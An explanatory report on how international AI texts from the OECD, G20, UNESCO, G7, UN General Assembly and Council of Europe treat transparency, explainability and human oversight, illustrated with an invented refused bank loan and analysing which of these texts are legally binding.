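# International AI principles on transparency, explainability and human oversight: what they require and whether they are law

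## The principles, the bodies behind them and the kinds of legal text

Between 2019 and 2024, six international bodies issued texts on how governments and companies should build and use artificial intelligence. The texts differ in length and legal force, but their principles overlap heavily. The shared principles are that people should know when an AI system affects them and be able to get an account of its output, and that humans should be able to intervene. Almost every government has endorsed at least one of the six texts. Whether a principle is legally binding depends on the kind of text it appears in and on whether a legislature has turned it into a duty.

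Most of these bodies now share an idea of what an AI system is, which comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based forum of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines an AI system as a machine that works out from its inputs how to produce an output, such as a prediction, content, a recommendation or a decision. Traditional software follows rules that a programmer wrote, so anyone who wants to know why it produced a result can, in principle, look up the rule. There may be no such rule to look up when a system infers its own way from input to output, and this is the source of much of the concern with transparency and oversight.

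### Transparency, explainability, interpretability and human oversight

Transparency means telling people that an AI system is in use, what it is for, what it can and cannot do, and how its developer built it. When a bank uses AI to score loan applications, an applicant mainly needs to know that software is scoring her, while the bank needs the developer to tell it about the system's known limitations, training data and test results. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, interprets transparency broadly in the explanatory report to its AI treaty, including, for instance, labels and watermarks on AI-generated content and records of where training data came from. It also expects states to balance disclosure against trade secrets, privacy and national security, so transparency in this sense does not mean publishing everything.

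Paragraphs 60 and 61 of the explanatory report distinguish explainability from interpretability, though many people use the terms interchangeably. Paragraph 60 defines explainability as the capacity to give an understandable account of why a system produced a particular output. If the bank can tell an applicant that her short credit history and two missed payments lowered her score, it has explained the output. The Council of Europe accepts that a list of the factors the system takes into account may sometimes be enough, and it considers explanation most important in fields such as healthcare, finance, immigration and criminal justice.

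In paragraph 61, interpretability means the extent to which a person can follow the system's internal logic from input to output. A simple scorecard that adds points for income and deducts them for missed payments is interpretable, because a person can redo the sum by hand. A large neural network is at most slightly interpretable. The bank may still be able to explain one of the network's outputs by testing which changes to the application would have changed the score. This gives the applicant a reason, though not necessarily an accurate one, without showing anyone how the network works internally.

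Both paragraphs have qualifications that matter when judging compliance. The Council of Europe makes explanation subject to technical feasibility and the state of the art. It acknowledges that even a system's designers often cannot trace the precise path to a given result, and it treats success as a matter of degree. The two paragraphs also overlap somewhat, since paragraph 61 mentions making outputs understandable to non-experts, which is close to explaining them. The explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but it is a clear official statement of a useful distinction between why a system produced an output and how the system works.

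Human oversight means arrangements that let people monitor an AI system and disregard, correct or stop it. At the bank, that could be a loan officer who sees the score and has the authority to lend anyway, and a manager who can switch the system off. The Council of Europe uses "oversight" more broadly, to include regulators, audits, certification schemes and impact assessments as well as human oversight. A bank could therefore have yearly audits and a published impact assessment but no loan officer who can overturn a score.

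### Who issued what

The OECD's principles came first, in a Recommendation that its Council adopted on 22 May 2019. A group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions and universities had worked out its scope over the previous winter. The Council revised the text on 8 November 2023 to update the definition of an AI system, and again on 3 May 2024, partly in response to generative AI. The second revision clarified what information people should receive about a system and added language on overriding or shutting down systems that behave in undesired ways.

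In June 2019, a month after the first version of the OECD Recommendation, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies met in Osaka and welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD text. This extended the principles to governments that had not backed the Recommendation. Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019) reported that 42 countries backed the original Recommendation, including the United States but not China, which is a G20 member.

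UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, took up the subject in November 2019, when its member states asked it to draft a global text on the ethics of AI. Its General Conference adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021. (Some trackers, Digital Policy Alert among them, give the following day.)

On 30 October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued the Hiroshima Process guiding principles and code of conduct, which directly address organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The OECD runs a reporting framework through which companies can publish what they do under the code. It launched version 2.0 in May 2026, and taking part remains voluntary, according to Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*.

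Two more texts followed in 2024. On 21 March the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. The United States proposed it, more than 120 states co-sponsored it, and it passed without a vote. On 17 May the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the only treaty among the six texts. It is meant to keep the development and use of AI in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU and eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Japan and Canada, took part in the negotiations. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

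| Text | Who stands behind it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation (2019, revised 2023 and 2024) | At least 48: the 38 OECD members, nine other states and the EU | Adhered |
| G20 AI Principles (2019) | 19 states and the EU; the African Union joined the G20 in 2023 | Welcomed the text at a summit |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | 193 member states at adoption, 194 now | Adopted it through the General Conference |
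| G7 Hiroshima principles and code (2023) | Seven states and the EU | Issued it as a group |
| UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 (2024) | 193 member states | Adopted it without a vote |
| Council of Europe treaty (2024) | 20 states and the EU | Signed it; only the EU has ratified |

Many pages still give the number of adherents to the OECD principles as 47, including the OECD's own overview as it stood in January 2026. That was right in 2024, when the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* gave the same number with the EU included. The OECD's 2024 implementation report, in a copy from Austria's federal chancellery, names the non-members that had joined by December 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, according to the Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025), which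 brings the total to 48. The article gives the number of non-member adherents as ten, which fits if the EU is the tenth. If it is not, the total is 49.

UNESCO's membership figure will soon change. The United States was not a member when the General Conference adopted the Recommendation. It rejoined in 2023, but in July 2025 it gave notice that it would withdraw at the end of December 2026.

The treaty figures come from the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, as of 23 October 2026. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, and the database showed no date of entry into force. The treaty has twenty signatures, far fewer than the UN's 193 members, but signing a treaty is a step towards a legal obligation, while joining a consensus in the General Assembly is not.

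### What each kind of text can do

Five of the six texts are soft law, meaning that they state expectations but create no legal obligation. The OECD describes its recommendations as a political commitment, with an expectation that adherents (the states and organisations that have formally endorsed the text) will do their best. No court can enforce a recommendation directly, and an adherent that performs poorly faces at most criticism in a periodic report. Codes of conduct, summit declarations and General Assembly resolutions of this sort are also non-binding, as is the guidance for companies on applying the AI Principles that the OECD published in February 2026.

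Once a treaty is in force, it binds the states that have ratified it. Ratification is the formal act by which a state, or in this case also the EU, consents to be bound. If a treaty requires ratification, signing it is not enough. The other parties can hold a state to its obligations, and many treaties set up a body to monitor compliance. The Council of Europe's AI treaty provides for a Conference of the Parties, which examines how far the parties are carrying out the treaty and makes recommendations. A treaty usually affects companies only through domestic law, and states have considerable freedom in how they write that law. Under the AI treaty, they may pass new legislation or rely on existing legislation, and even administrative measures without legal force can count as implementation. The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to private companies through its AI Act.

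The AI Act is an EU regulation, which for companies is the strongest kind of text on the list. A regulation applies directly in all 27 member states without any national parliament having to act. It can impose duties on companies, public authorities and individuals, and the AI Act also covers firms outside the EU that sell AI systems there. National authorities do most of the enforcing and can investigate and fine. The European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models, and national courts apply regulations in the disputes they hear. The Act is dated 13 June 2024. The Council of Europe gives 13 March 2024, which was the day of the European Parliament's vote. The law firm White & Case notes that the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in 2026, so older copies of the Act and commentaries from 2024 or 2025 may give the wrong duties or deadlines.

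An EU directive requires member states to achieve a result by a deadline, and each state writes its own law to do so. A company's duties come from that national law, which can vary between countries. If a state misses the deadline, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A citizen can sometimes rely on the directive itself against the state, where its terms are clear and unconditional, but cannot use it on its own to impose a duty on a private company. The EU's new rules on liability for defective products, including software, are a directive.

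Technical standards come from expert bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its European counterparts. They set out in detail how to do things such as keep logs or test a system for accuracy. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it, and the other party to the contract can enforce a contractual requirement. When the Commission publishes the reference of a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. An ISO certificate does not bring that presumption unless the Official Journal lists the standard behind it.

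A court judgment binds the parties to the case, and the winner can enforce it through the courts. Its wider effect depends on the court and the country. In common-law systems such as those of England, Canada and the United States, the legal reasoning of a higher court binds the courts below it. When the Court of Justice interprets an EU law, national courts in all member states must follow that interpretation. A small-claims tribunal's decision binds only the parties.

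### Provider and deployer

The international texts mostly address a loosely defined group. The OECD calls them "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active part in the life of a system, from planning to retirement. That is too vague for a law that imposes fines, so the AI Act divides the group into defined roles and assigns most of the duties to two of them.

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. The software firm that sells the loan-scoring system is the provider, and the bank is the deployer. The loan officer is neither, because she works under the bank's authority. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a private letter is not a deployer, because the use is personal. The loan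 applicant is neither a provider nor a deployer, but the person the duties protect.

A bank that builds its own credit scoring system and uses it is both provider and deployer under the Act. A bank that buys such a system can also take on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the system or modifies it substantially. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, one of a list of sensitive uses and product safety functions that carry the heaviest duties. Providers and deployers have quite different duties, so an organisation needs to know which role or roles it has to work out what the Act requires of it.

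### The order of work

The bank, or anyone checking on it, starts by reading the principle to see what it asks for and of whom. The second step is to check whether the text binds anyone, which is quick for most of the six. If it does not bind the bank, domestic law, such as an EU regulation or a national statute, may still impose the same requirement, and the third step is to find that duty and the date from which it applies. The fourth is to carry out the duty by writing the notice, preparing the explanation and giving the loan officer real authority over the score. Liability comes last because it depends partly on separate rules. A company can comply with every duty in the AI Act and still owe compensation for a defective product, and it can breach one of those duties without harming anyone.

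## What the OECD and UNESCO principles ask for

The clauses on transparency, explanation and oversight in the OECD and UNESCO recommendations would fit on about two pages, but they are hard to apply because much depends on short qualifying phrases and on words that neither organisation defines. An invented case makes the difficulties easier to see.

A woman applies online to her bank for a €12,000 loan to replace the car she drives to work. The bank scores applicants from 0 to 100 with a machine-learning system bought from a software firm, and it normally refuses anyone below 60. She scores 52. A loan officer who could approve the loan anyway confirms the refusal without opening her file. The bank writes to tell her that it used an AI system and that she did not meet its lending criteria, and gives her the number of a helpline whose staff cannot change decisions. According to the bank's records,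 a short credit history and two missed payments lowered her score most. She actually paid one of those bills on time, but a credit bureau recorded it as missed, and she does not know about the mistake.

### The OECD's four kinds of information

In principle 1.3, the OECD asks AI actors, here both the software firm and the bank, to provide "meaningful information" for four purposes. This information should be appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art.

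The broadest purpose is to give people a general understanding of AI systems, including their capabilities and limitations. Since this doesn't require explaining individual decisions, the bank could do it with a web page that explains what the score predicts and for which applicants it is least reliable.

People should also know when they are interacting with an AI system, including at work. Read literally, this might not cover someone who fills in an ordinary web form that an AI system scores later. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, a commentary on the principle, says more broadly that people should know when an organisation uses AI for a prediction, recommendation or decision. It adds that disclosure should be proportionate to the importance of the interaction, and that the spread of AI may make disclosure less feasible or desirable in some cases.

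The third purpose is to let people understand an output that affects them. "Where feasible and useful", AI actors should give them plain information on the data, factors, processes "and/or" logic behind it. The "and/or" probably allows the bank to name the two main factors without explaining how the model combines them.

Finally, people harmed by an AI system's output should get information that enables them to challenge it. The words "where feasible and useful" do not apply here. The OECD does not list what the information must contain, so the test is whether the person could use it to challenge the output. The bank's letter fails this test because the applicant cannot dispute a missed payment that nobody has told her about. Under this principle, the bank should give her the information but does not have to have anyone consider her challenge. The OECD's February 2026 guidance for companies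 comes closer to this, suggesting that those developing and deploying AI set up ways for people to appeal outcomes.

The OECD says an explanation can give the main factors in a decision, the factors that determined it, the data or logic behind it, or the reason a similar-looking case had a different outcome. The bank could therefore tell the applicant that someone with her income and no missed payments would have passed, if that is true. It would not normally have to disclose source code or datasets, which may be trade secrets and would be of little help to most applicants.

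### The OECD on oversight, shutdown and records

Principle 1.2(b) asks for safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". The words "such as" make oversight only an example, so a bank could argue that regular testing for bias is a safeguard too. That would be a weak defence if no one at the bank could override a score, because the safeguards are meant to protect values that include dignity and autonomy. The safeguards should also address misuse and uses outside the system's intended purpose, such as screening job applicants with a score designed for loans.

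Under principle 1.4(b), there should be mechanisms, "as appropriate", for overriding, repairing or safely decommissioning a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This mainly concerns the system as a whole, while the loan officer's power to set aside one score fits better under 1.2(b). The OECD does not specify who must provide the mechanisms. A bank can usually stop using a system it bought, but it may need the software firm to repair it, so the contract between them matters. The word "safely" also matters, because if the bank has no staff who can assess applications by hand, switching off the system also stops its lending.

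Principle 1.5 makes AI actors accountable for the proper functioning of their systems, according to their roles. It also asks them to ensure that they can trace the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system well enough to analyse its outputs and respond to inquiries. In the loan case, the bank should be able to find the data and the model version that produced the score of 52. Without those records, nobody could discover that the credit bureau's mistake had affected the score.

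The OECD guidance suggests recording, where relevant and feasible, the source of the data, the complete code and how to run it to reproduce an output, how people use the outputs, how the company monitors performance, and the system's known limitations and biases. The software firm would hold much of this information, so the bank would need to ask for it when it buys the system.

Under the OECD principles, an accountable organisation makes sure that its systems work properly and can demonstrate it, for example by documenting key decisions or, where justified, allowing an audit. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* distinguishes this from liability, the adverse legal consequences of an act or omission, such as having to pay compensation.

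### What the 2024 revision changed

The annex containing the G20 AI Principles (2019) keeps the OECD's original wording, so it shows what the OECD asked for before 2024.

| Subject | 2019 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General information | An understanding of AI systems | The same, including capabilities and limitations |
| Understanding an output | Information that enables it, with no detail on content | Plain information on data, factors, processes and/or logic, "where feasible and useful" |
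| Challenging an output | Plain information on the factors and the logic | Information that enables a challenge, with no detail on content |
| Human role | "Capacity for human determination" | "Capacity for human agency and oversight", including against misuse |
| Override, repair and shutdown | No clause | Principle 1.4(b) |
| Traceability | Part of the safety principle, 1.4 | Part of the accountability principle, 1.5 |

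The second and third rows matter most to someone whom a bank has refused credit. The 2019 text called for plain information on the factors and logic behind a decision so that people could challenge it, qualified only by context and the state of the art. The revision extended that information to everyone affected by an output and added data sources, but only where providing it is feasible and useful. The OECD describes the change as a clarification. It is probably an improvement for most people, but the refused applicant has lost a fairly definite promise of the factors and logic. She can still argue that she needs the factors to challenge the refusal, and in a credit case it is hard to see how the bank could rebut that.

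The new wording on the human role may also have made the text less strict. In an older commentary, the OECD explained "human determination" as a "human in the loop", which usually means a person who takes part in each decision. "Oversight" can also mean that someone monitors the results and steps in only when something looks wrong. The new clause on override and shutdown partly makes up for this, because the 2019 principles did not mention stopping a system.

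### UNESCO on human decisions and responsibility

UNESCO (2021) addresses its Recommendation to member states, both as users of AI and as lawmakers, and offers it to companies as ethical guidance.

Under paragraph 26 of the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, anyone who chooses to use AI should be able to justify both that choice and the method. The method should be proportionate to a legitimate aim, respect human rights, suit the context and have a rigorous scientific basis. If a decision's effects would be permanent or hard to undo, or if lives may depend on it, "final human determination should apply". The paragraph also rejects the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

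A loan refusal is not a matter of life and death, though it can be difficult to reverse, depending on the facts. The applicant can try another bank, but if that bank buys data from the same credit bureau, the same mistake may count against her again. If the refusal leaves her unable to get to work and she loses her job, an apology from the bank will not restore it.

Under paragraph 35 of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, governments should make sure that a human being or an existing legal entity always answers, both ethically and legally, for each stage of an AI system's life. A bank, for example, could not answer a complaint by blaming its software. Under paragraph 36, people may choose to rely on AI in limited contexts because it is effective, but an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility, and as a rule people should not cede life-and-death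 decisions to AI.

Like the Council of Europe, UNESCO also counts public oversight, such as a regulator's inspection of the bank.

### UNESCO on reasons, review and explanation

In paragraph 37, UNESCO gives reasons for transparency, including that it is "necessary" for liability regimes to work effectively. UNESCO does not argue this at length, but the loan case shows why it is plausible. If the applicant never learns about the false missed payment, she has little chance of proving that it harmed her. "Necessary" is a bit strong, since a court can sometimes order a company to hand over evidence or presume a fact against it. Still, someone who does not know that a machine scored her is unlikely to go to court. UNESCO also warns in the same paragraph that a lack of transparency may infringe the right to a fair trial and an effective remedy.

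Paragraph 38 of UNESCO's Recommendation contains the most practical demands. People should be "fully informed" when AI makes or informs a decision, and should be able to ask for explanatory information. If the decision affects their rights and freedoms, they should also have access to the reasons for it and be able to make submissions to a designated member of staff who can review and correct it. UNESCO does not require the company to publish that person's name, but the applicant has to be able to reach them. The bank's helpline does not qualify, because its staff cannot correct decisions. The loan officer can, but the letter includes no way for the applicant to contact the officer.

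Under paragraph 39 of UNESCO's Recommendation, transparency may also require an organisation to share code or datasets where there are serious threats to human rights. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021), Singapore objected during the negotiations that the clause did not specify who should receive the code or datasets, and that such a general requirement might harm privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. The states kept the clause without naming a recipient.

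Paragraph 40 covers explainability, which UNESCO defines broadly enough to include how each part of an algorithm contributes to the outcome. The Council of Europe would call some of that interpretability. UNESCO also asks for a "meaningful explanation" with any decision whose impact on the end user is "not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk". The wording is ungrammatical, but it probably means that an organisation may skip the explanation only if the effect is temporary, easy to reverse or low-risk for some other reason. The person should receive the explanation with the decision, without having to ask for it. Read literally, "end user" means the loan officer, who uses the scoring system, but the paragraph makes sense only if the term also covers the applicant, since the decision affects her.

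Most of these demands were not in the draft that 24 independent experts prepared and UNESCO (2020) sent to governments in September 2020. The draft stated that people "have the right to be aware" of algorithmic decisions, but it did not mention access to reasons, a designated member of staff or a meaningful explanation. It reserved the final decision for humans only in matters of life and death. Later rounds of comments and negotiation added the three missing demands and extended human determination to decisions that are hard to reverse. They also removed the word "right" from the provision on being informed about algorithmic processing. Some governments wanted to keep to the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the UNESCO rapporteur recorded a consensus for the change.

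### Where the two texts differ

Under the OECD principles, an applicant turned down by a bank should get information that enables them to challenge the decision. UNESCO also wants someone at the bank to hear the challenge and be able to act on it. Where a decision's effects are hard to reverse, UNESCO wants a human to make the final decision, while the OECD asks only for a capacity for oversight suited to the context. UNESCO also expects organisations to justify their choice to use AI, which these OECD principles do not require.

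The OECD expects AI actors to describe a system's limitations and to be able to repair it or take it out of service. Paragraphs 35 to 41 of the UNESCO text contain nothing as specific on either point. A bank that follows only those paragraphs could have a good complaints process but no plan for switching off a faulty model.

Neither text defines "meaningful", sets a deadline for an explanation, or specifies who has to prove that an explanation was not feasible. They also don't specify how much attention a person must give a case before the decision counts as human. The loan officer who confirmed the refusal without opening the file had the authority that both organisations want to see, but did not use it.

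Regulators have filled some of these gaps. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists six types of explanation, including the reasons for the decision in non-technical language, what data was used and how, and who to contact for a human review. A bank that covered these could reasonably claim to have given a meaningful explanation, although that might not satisfy the law.

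### What the qualifiers do

Under the OECD's phrase "appropriate to the context", the amount of information required depends on the stakes. A music app need not justify each song it recommends, but a bank that refuses a loan should explain the refusal. The phrase can therefore raise the standard as well as lower it. UNESCO's version, "appropriate to the context and impact", makes this clearer because it refers to the effect on the person.

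"State of the art" ties the standard to what current techniques allow. An AI actor is not expected to give an explanation that nobody knows how to produce, but the standard rises as methods improve, so an explanation that was good enough in 2019 might not be today.

"Where feasible and useful" is the qualifier most open to abuse. Feasibility depends partly on which model the bank has chosen. A model that adds up weighted factors, such as logistic regression, is easier to explain than a complex one but may be less accurate. The OECD's *What explainable AI is, why it matters* describes this trade-off and suggests that slightly lower accuracy may be acceptable where the consequences are substantial and the gain in comprehensibility is large. If the bank chose a complex model that predicts defaults only slightly better than a simple one, it should not be able to use that complexity as a reason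 to explain nothing. "Useful" is also open to abuse, because the OECD does not specify to whom the information must be useful. The applicant would find the two factors very useful, even if the bank considers them routine.

UNESCO qualifies its principles more generally, acknowledging in paragraph 11 that they may conflict. Transparency can conflict with privacy, for instance, if explaining one customer's score would reveal another's data. Organisations should then weigh the principles in context, which a bank does not do by citing trade secrets in general terms. Any limit on human rights must also have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

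### Is the flexible wording justified?

The main argument for this flexibility is that the same short text has to cover everything from spam filters to software that helps judges decide sentences. A fixed rule would probably be too strict for the first or too lax for the second. The OECD also warns that requiring explainability can make some systems less accurate, because developers may have to cut the number of variables to what a human can follow. It can also affect privacy and security, and may burden small companies more than large ones. In *Evolving with innovation*, its post on the 2024 update, the OECD adds that governments can adapt non-binding principles to national circumstances at a manageable pace.

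Governments may accept more demanding wording when no court can enforce it, and the UNESCO negotiations support this to some extent. The rapporteur reported that when Russia and Iran wanted to add a reference to domestic legislation to a paragraph on open data, a large majority refused, partly because the Recommendation was non-binding anyway and partly because states had agreed not to weaken the text.

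The main argument against this vague wording is that the organisation that should provide the information also decides whether providing it is feasible, useful and appropriate. Neither text assigns anyone to check that decision. The bank can send its one-line letter, call it appropriate to the context and never be told otherwise. Vague wording can also hurt companies that want to comply, which was part of Singapore's complaint about sharing code. In its 2024 review, the OECD concluded that the substance of some provisions needed clarifying.

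The OECD's 2026 guidance adds detail but only partly settles this. It asks for "clear, accessible, and meaningful explanations", especially where automated decisions may significantly affect people, but only among its examples for companies that develop and deploy AI. Companies that merely use AI in their products and services should "consider" disclosing it. *A new OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, from the civil society network OECD Watch, places banks among the users. A bank that buys its scoring system might therefore argue that only the lighter expectation applies to it, even though the Recommendation counts anyone who deploys or operates AI as an AI actor. OECD Watch found the guidance useful but was disappointed that it did not set out the range of harms AI can cause. TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body at the OECD, was harsher, concluding in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach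 of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* that the guidance failed to deliver on its potential.

On balance, it makes sense to let organisations choose how to explain a decision, but much less sense to let them choose whether to explain it. Under UNESCO's paragraph 40, whether a person should get an explanation depends on how the decision affects her, and the organisation can choose the form. The OECD could have made the same distinction in 2024, but it applied "where feasible and useful" to the explanation itself.

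### A checklist, applied to the refused loan

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is a longer set of questions, mainly for officials who buy AI systems. The list below covers only the clauses discussed here and UNESCO's paragraph 43 on traceability. Someone outside the bank could answer most of it using the letter and a few documents.

| Question | Basis | Answer for the bank |
|---|---|---|
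| 1. Can the bank justify using AI, and this method, for the task? | UNESCO 26 | No. It never compared the system with a simpler model |
| 2. Has it told the public what the system can and cannot do? | OECD 1.3(i) | No. Its website does not mention any limitations |
| 3. Did it tell the applicant that AI informed the decision? | OECD 1.3(ii), UNESCO 38 | Yes, in the letter |
| 4. Did it give her the main reasons in plain language? | OECD 1.3(iii), UNESCO 38 and 40 | No. "Lending criteria" could mean anything |
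| 5. Could she spot a factual error from what she received? | OECD 1.3(iv) | No. The letter omits the missed payments |
| 6. Can she put her case to a designated member of staff? | UNESCO 38 | No. She has only a general helpline |
| 7. Can the person she reaches correct the decision? | UNESCO 38 | No. Helpline staff have no such power |
| 8. Could someone at the bank have departed from the score? | OECD 1.2(b) | Yes. The loan officer had the authority |
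| 9. Did a person make the final decision? | UNESCO 26, if the refusal is hard to reverse | Yes, but only formally |
| 10. Can the bank stop the system and still assess applications? | OECD 1.4(b) | Yes. Trained staff can do it by hand |
| 11. Can it trace the score to the data and model version behind it? | OECD 1.5(b), UNESCO 43 | Yes, from its logs |
| 12. Is a person or company responsible for each stage? | UNESCO 35 | Yes. The software firm built the system and the bank used it |

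The bank scores six out of twelve, but where it fails matters more than the total. It has reasonable control over its system but has told the applicant almost nothing, so an auditor who checked only its internal controls could give it a good report.

A qualifier may excuse a "no", but the bank should then have to name the qualifier and give its reasons. It has no good excuse on question 4. Telling the applicant the two main factors was feasible because the bank's records already contain them, and it would have been useful because one of them is partly wrong. The bank has a better argument on questions 6 and 7. UNESCO's provision for a designated member of staff applies to decisions that affect a person's "rights and freedoms", and nobody has a right to a loan. The applicant could reply that the refusal rests on false personal data and so affects her right to privacy and data protection. The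 UNESCO paragraph can be read either way, but her reading seems better.

Question 9 shows the limits of yes-or-no questions. The officer did make the final decision, and neither text requires an officer to open the file before deciding. Anyone using the checklist should therefore also ask how often officers depart from the score and how long they spend on each case. An officer who has confirmed several thousand refusals in a row is probably exercising little independent judgment.

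A better letter would change the answers to questions 4 to 7. It would name the short credit history and the two missed payments, identify the credit bureau that supplied the data, and give direct contact details for an officer who can reverse the refusal. The applicant could then send proof that she had paid the bill on time, and the bank could correct the record and score her again. She might still score below 60, since her credit history would still be short and one missed payment would remain.

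## Whether the recommendations, codes and resolutions bind anyone

The bank that refused the car loan failed half of the checklist based on the OECD and UNESCO principles. None of the five soft-law texts binds the bank, although UNESCO's members have some procedural duties. The bank's failure therefore has legal consequences only if another rule gives the principles legal effect. That can happen when a legislature copies a principle, a contract includes it or a company claims to follow it.

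### A test in five steps

The same five questions work for almost any international text on AI:

1. What form does the text take? An organisation's founding treaty usually determines which kinds of text can bind its members.
2. Did states consent to be bound? Ratification is the clearest sign, though states can consent in other ways.
3. Are the verbs mandatory? "Shall" usually creates a duty, while "should" usually makes a recommendation.
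4. Whom does the text address? A duty on governments is not yet a duty on a bank.
5. Who can enforce it, and what can they do about a breach?

Consent matters most, because the other signs can mislead. In 1994 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held that the signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, although nobody had called them a treaty. Mandatory wording can also make a voluntary text look binding. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the edition published after the vote, states that the use of AI "must not violate or abuse human rights" and that AI processes "shall" not go beyond what a legitimate aim requires, but states apply the whole text voluntarily. Legal force does not depend on enforcement either, since a treaty can bind a state even if no court can hear a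 complaint about it.

### Applying the test

Article 5 of the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* allows the organisation to take decisions, which normally bind all its members, or make recommendations. The AI principles are a recommendation, and their opening line cites Article 5(b), the provision for recommendations. The OECD Council "recommends" that adherents implement the principles and "calls on" AI actors to do the same. The bank is therefore one of those addressed, but it never agreed to the principles, and its government made only a political commitment to do its best.

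As White & Case's *AI Watch* points out, the OECD relies on adherents to enforce the principles in their own jurisdictions. The next periodic report to the OECD Council is due by May 2029, five years after the revision, and later reports may be a decade apart.

The G20 has no founding treaty that could make its texts binding, and its leaders called the AI principles non-binding when they welcomed them in Osaka. The G20 text adds little for members that have also adhered to the OECD Recommendation, but it matters more for China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, which have not.

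UNESCO's *Toward a draft text of a recommendation* describes a recommendation as a text that sets out principles and norms and "invites" member states to take whatever steps are needed. The AI Recommendation more explicitly asks states to apply it "on a voluntary basis", and under paragraph 141 it does not alter their existing obligations or rights under international law. The voting rules also suggest that recommendations are not binding. A simple majority can adopt a recommendation, while under UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) even an amendment that creates new obligations for members needs acceptance by two thirds of them. It would be strange if a simple majority could create such obligations through a recommendation. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes the Recommendation as something that "commits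 all 194 Member States", which is a fair description of the politics but legally misleading.

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can make recommendations to states, but it can bind them only on internal UN matters such as the budget. Resolution 78/265 calls on states and others to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. This goes further than anything in the OECD principles, but it is still a recommendation.

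The G7's Hiroshima code is for developers of advanced AI, so it isn't really addressed to a bank that buys a scoring system. Outsiders can check what a developer reports through the OECD's framework, but a developer that doesn't report faces no penalty.

| Text | Form | Consent to be bound? | Main verbs | Addressees | Enforcement | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | Recommendation under Article 5(b) | No, a political commitment | "Recommends", "calls on", "should" | Adherents and AI actors | None, only periodic reports to the Council | No |
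| G20 AI Principles | Annex to a ministerial statement | No | "Welcome", "should" | G20 governments and AI actors | None | No |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Recommendation under Article IV.4 | No, voluntary application | Mostly "should", sometimes "must" | Member states, with guidance for companies | None on the content | No, but the Constitution adds procedural duties |
| Resolution 78/265 | General Assembly resolution | No | "Calls upon", "encourages" | Member states and others | None | No |
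| G7 Hiroshima code | Code of conduct | No | "Should" | Developers of advanced AI | None, only voluntary reports | No |

### What UNESCO's members have to do

UNESCO's Constitution is a treaty, and it attaches two duties to every recommendation. One, in Article IV.4, requires each member state to submit the text to its "competent authorities" within a year of the end of the session that adopted it. The session that adopted the AI Recommendation ended on 24 November 2021, so governments had until 24 November 2022. The Constitution does not define competent authorities, but the term presumably means whichever bodies could act on the text, such as a parliament or a ministry. A parliament that received the AI Recommendation on time could have rejected every paragraph without putting its country in breach of any obligation.

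Under Article VIII, members must also report on what they have done about recommendations, at times the General Conference sets. A government could meet this requirement by reporting that it had done nothing. The General Conference considers the reports or summaries of them.

States face little pressure to meet even these duties. A member more than about two years behind on its contributions normally loses its vote, but the Constitution has no such penalty for a missing report. Disputes about what the Constitution means can go to the International Court of Justice or an arbitral tribunal. Such a case could settle what a state has to report, but not whether a bank properly explained a refusal.

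According to Japan's National Diet Library (2025), UNESCO's first consolidated report on another recommendation from the same session, on open science, drew on reports from 77 countries, about 40% of the membership. UNESCO's evaluation of periodic reporting on its culture conventions and recommendations found that the reports took a lot of staff time and money, that the quality of the data was mixed, and that people inside and outside the organisation made too little use of them. Reporting therefore gives outsiders some information about what governments have done, but it probably does not push many governments to do more.

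### The United States and UNESCO

As of early December 2026, the United States is still a full member of UNESCO. It gave notice of withdrawal on 22 July 2025, which takes effect on 31 December 2026 under Article II.6 of UNESCO's Constitution. South Asian Herald's *United States to withdraw from UNESCO by end of 2026* gives the same date. Pages that give 2025 as the year of withdrawal are mistakenly using the year of the notice.

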